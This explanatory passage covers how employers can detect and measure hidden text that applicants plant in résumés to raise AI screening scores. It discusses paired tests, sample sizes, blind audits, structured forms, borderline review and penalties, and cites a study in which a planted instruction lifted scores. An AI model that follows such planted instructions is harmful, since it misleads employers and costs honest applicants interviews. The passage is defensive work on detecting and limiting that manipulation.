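Someone who finds suspicious text in a document can use a paired test to measure how much it steers the system's score for that document. They make a copy without the text and have the system score both versions many times, keeping everything else the same.

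A third version keeps the suspicious text but leaves out an ordinary passage of the same length, to show how much a harmless edit changes the score.

Suppose an employer scores résumés out of 100 and interviews everyone who gets at least 70. Its software finds a hidden passage in one résumé. The employer scores that résumé 50 times with the passage and 50 times without it, and the scores for each version have a standard deviation of 6 points.

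| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 72.4 |
| Hidden passage removed | 68.9 |
| Ordinary passage removed | 72.0 |

The hidden passage raised the average by 3.5 points. With 50 runs of each version, the 95 per cent margin of error on a difference is about 2.4 points, so the true effect is probably between 1.1 and 5.9. The ordinary passage changed the average by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The hidden passage moved the average from below the pass mark to above it, so if places were limited, another applicant probably lost an interview because of it.

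Ten runs of each version would not have been enough. The margin of error would have been about 5.3 points, and the employer could have wrongly concluded that the passage was harmless. If s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the smallest shift the tester wants to detect, a useful rule is:

runs of each version ≈ 16 × (s ÷ d)²

This gives about a four-in-five chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5 per cent significance level. In this example, a 7-point shift takes about 12 runs of each version, a 3.5-point shift takes 47, and a 1-point shift takes 576. Halving the shift quadruples the runs needed.

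Whether an attack is judged to work also depends on the threshold used. *ResumeShield* counts an attack as successful if the model follows the planted text, the score rises by more than 10 points out of 100, or the candidate moves into the most favourable category. The shift in this example is too small to meet the 10-point rule, and it would meet the category rule only if passing the mark put the candidate in the top category.

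For a new application, the employer can delete the hidden text and use the score the application gets without it, so it doesn't need a paired test. The test is more useful for deciding whether to reopen an earlier decision. That requires the original file, the instructions and access to the same version of the model, so an organisation has to preserve all three before it suspects a problem.

A paired test works only on text that someone already suspects. If an employer tested 20 sentences in each of 1,000 résumés, about 500 harmless sentences would appear to raise the score by chance. A real effect doesn't prove misconduct either, because removing a true statement that the applicant knows Java should lower her score for a Java job.

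### Audits by people who haven't seen the advice

An organisation can run a blind audit without first suspecting planted text. It picks cases at random, including rejected ones, and removes the AI's score and summary. Two people then assess each case separately. If they agree with each other but not with the AI, someone can inspect the extracted text and run a paired test. The audit uses two people because reviewers often disagree with each other even when no AI is involved.

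Audits are better at finding an unreliable system than at finding rare planted text. If 1 per cent of applicants plant text, a random sample of 200 will contain two on average, but about 13 per cent of such samples will contain none. Auditing only the candidates who passed may not help much. In the earlier example, where ten of 1,000 applicants planted text, a small boost raised their share from 1 per cent of all applicants to about 1.6 per cent of those who passed.

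A blind auditor can correct for a hidden instruction without knowing it exists, because the rendered page doesn't show it. She has less protection against a visible claim, such as a false certificate. If the certificate affects the AI's recommendation, it may also mislead her, and the audit will then appear to confirm that recommendation.

### Forms, close reading and penalties

Baxi and colleagues recommend relying less on self-promotional free text and looking more closely at candidates near a cutoff. They did not test either measure.

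An employer could replace part of the résumé with a form that asks for dates of employment, licence numbers and answers to specific questions. A field that accepts only a date leaves no room for an instruction. Having software sort an ordinary résumé into fields doesn't give the same protection, because the software can copy a hidden list of skills into the applicant's record. People can still lie on a form, so someone has to check the important answers. A form is also a poor substitute for a manuscript or legal argument, where the reader has to judge the free text.

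Where free text is necessary, giving it less weight limits the damage. If a cover letter accounts for 20 per cent of the total score, planted text that adds 10 points to the letter's score adds only 2 to the total. But an honest applicant's explanation of an unusual career also counts for less.

Reading borderline cases closely is easier to target. In the earlier bell-curve example, candidates needed a 7 to pass and planted text added 0.35, so everyone who passed because of that text would score between 7 and 7.35. A recruiter could cover that band by reading about 70 of every 1,000 applications. If she also read those scoring between 6.65 and 7, she would read about 170 in total and give honest applicants in that range a second chance. She should judge the applications without seeing their scores, as in a blind audit.

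That band of borderline scores is too narrow to catch stronger planted text. With DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, the instruction in Baxi and colleagues' study raised less experienced candidates well above any borderline. An employer worried about such large jumps also has to read some of the highest-scoring applications closely.

Penalties can discourage planting, but only if applicants expect to be caught. In the same bell-curve example, planted text raises an average applicant's chance of passing from 16 to 26 per cent. If the only penalty is rejection, planting still improves that applicant's chances unless the employer catches more than about 38 per cent of the people who do it. A harsher penalty, such as a ban on future applications, could deter people at a lower detection rate. The employer also has to be reasonably sure who added the text, because it could have come from a template or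 a recruiter.

Automatically rejecting flagged résumés would punish too many innocent applicants, since about one in seven of the Hybrid Cascade Detector's flags was wrong. *ResumeShield* recommends having a person review each flagged résumé along with the evidence. It also warns that false alarms may affect some applicants more than others, because unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates available to them. An employer can also ask the applicant for an explanation before deciding.

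Penalties work best when the rule is clear. An employer can ban hidden text and any instruction addressed to an AI system, and it can punish an applicant for a false certificate. But it can hardly punish her for writing that she is exceptionally well qualified, even if she added the sentence only because it raises her score.
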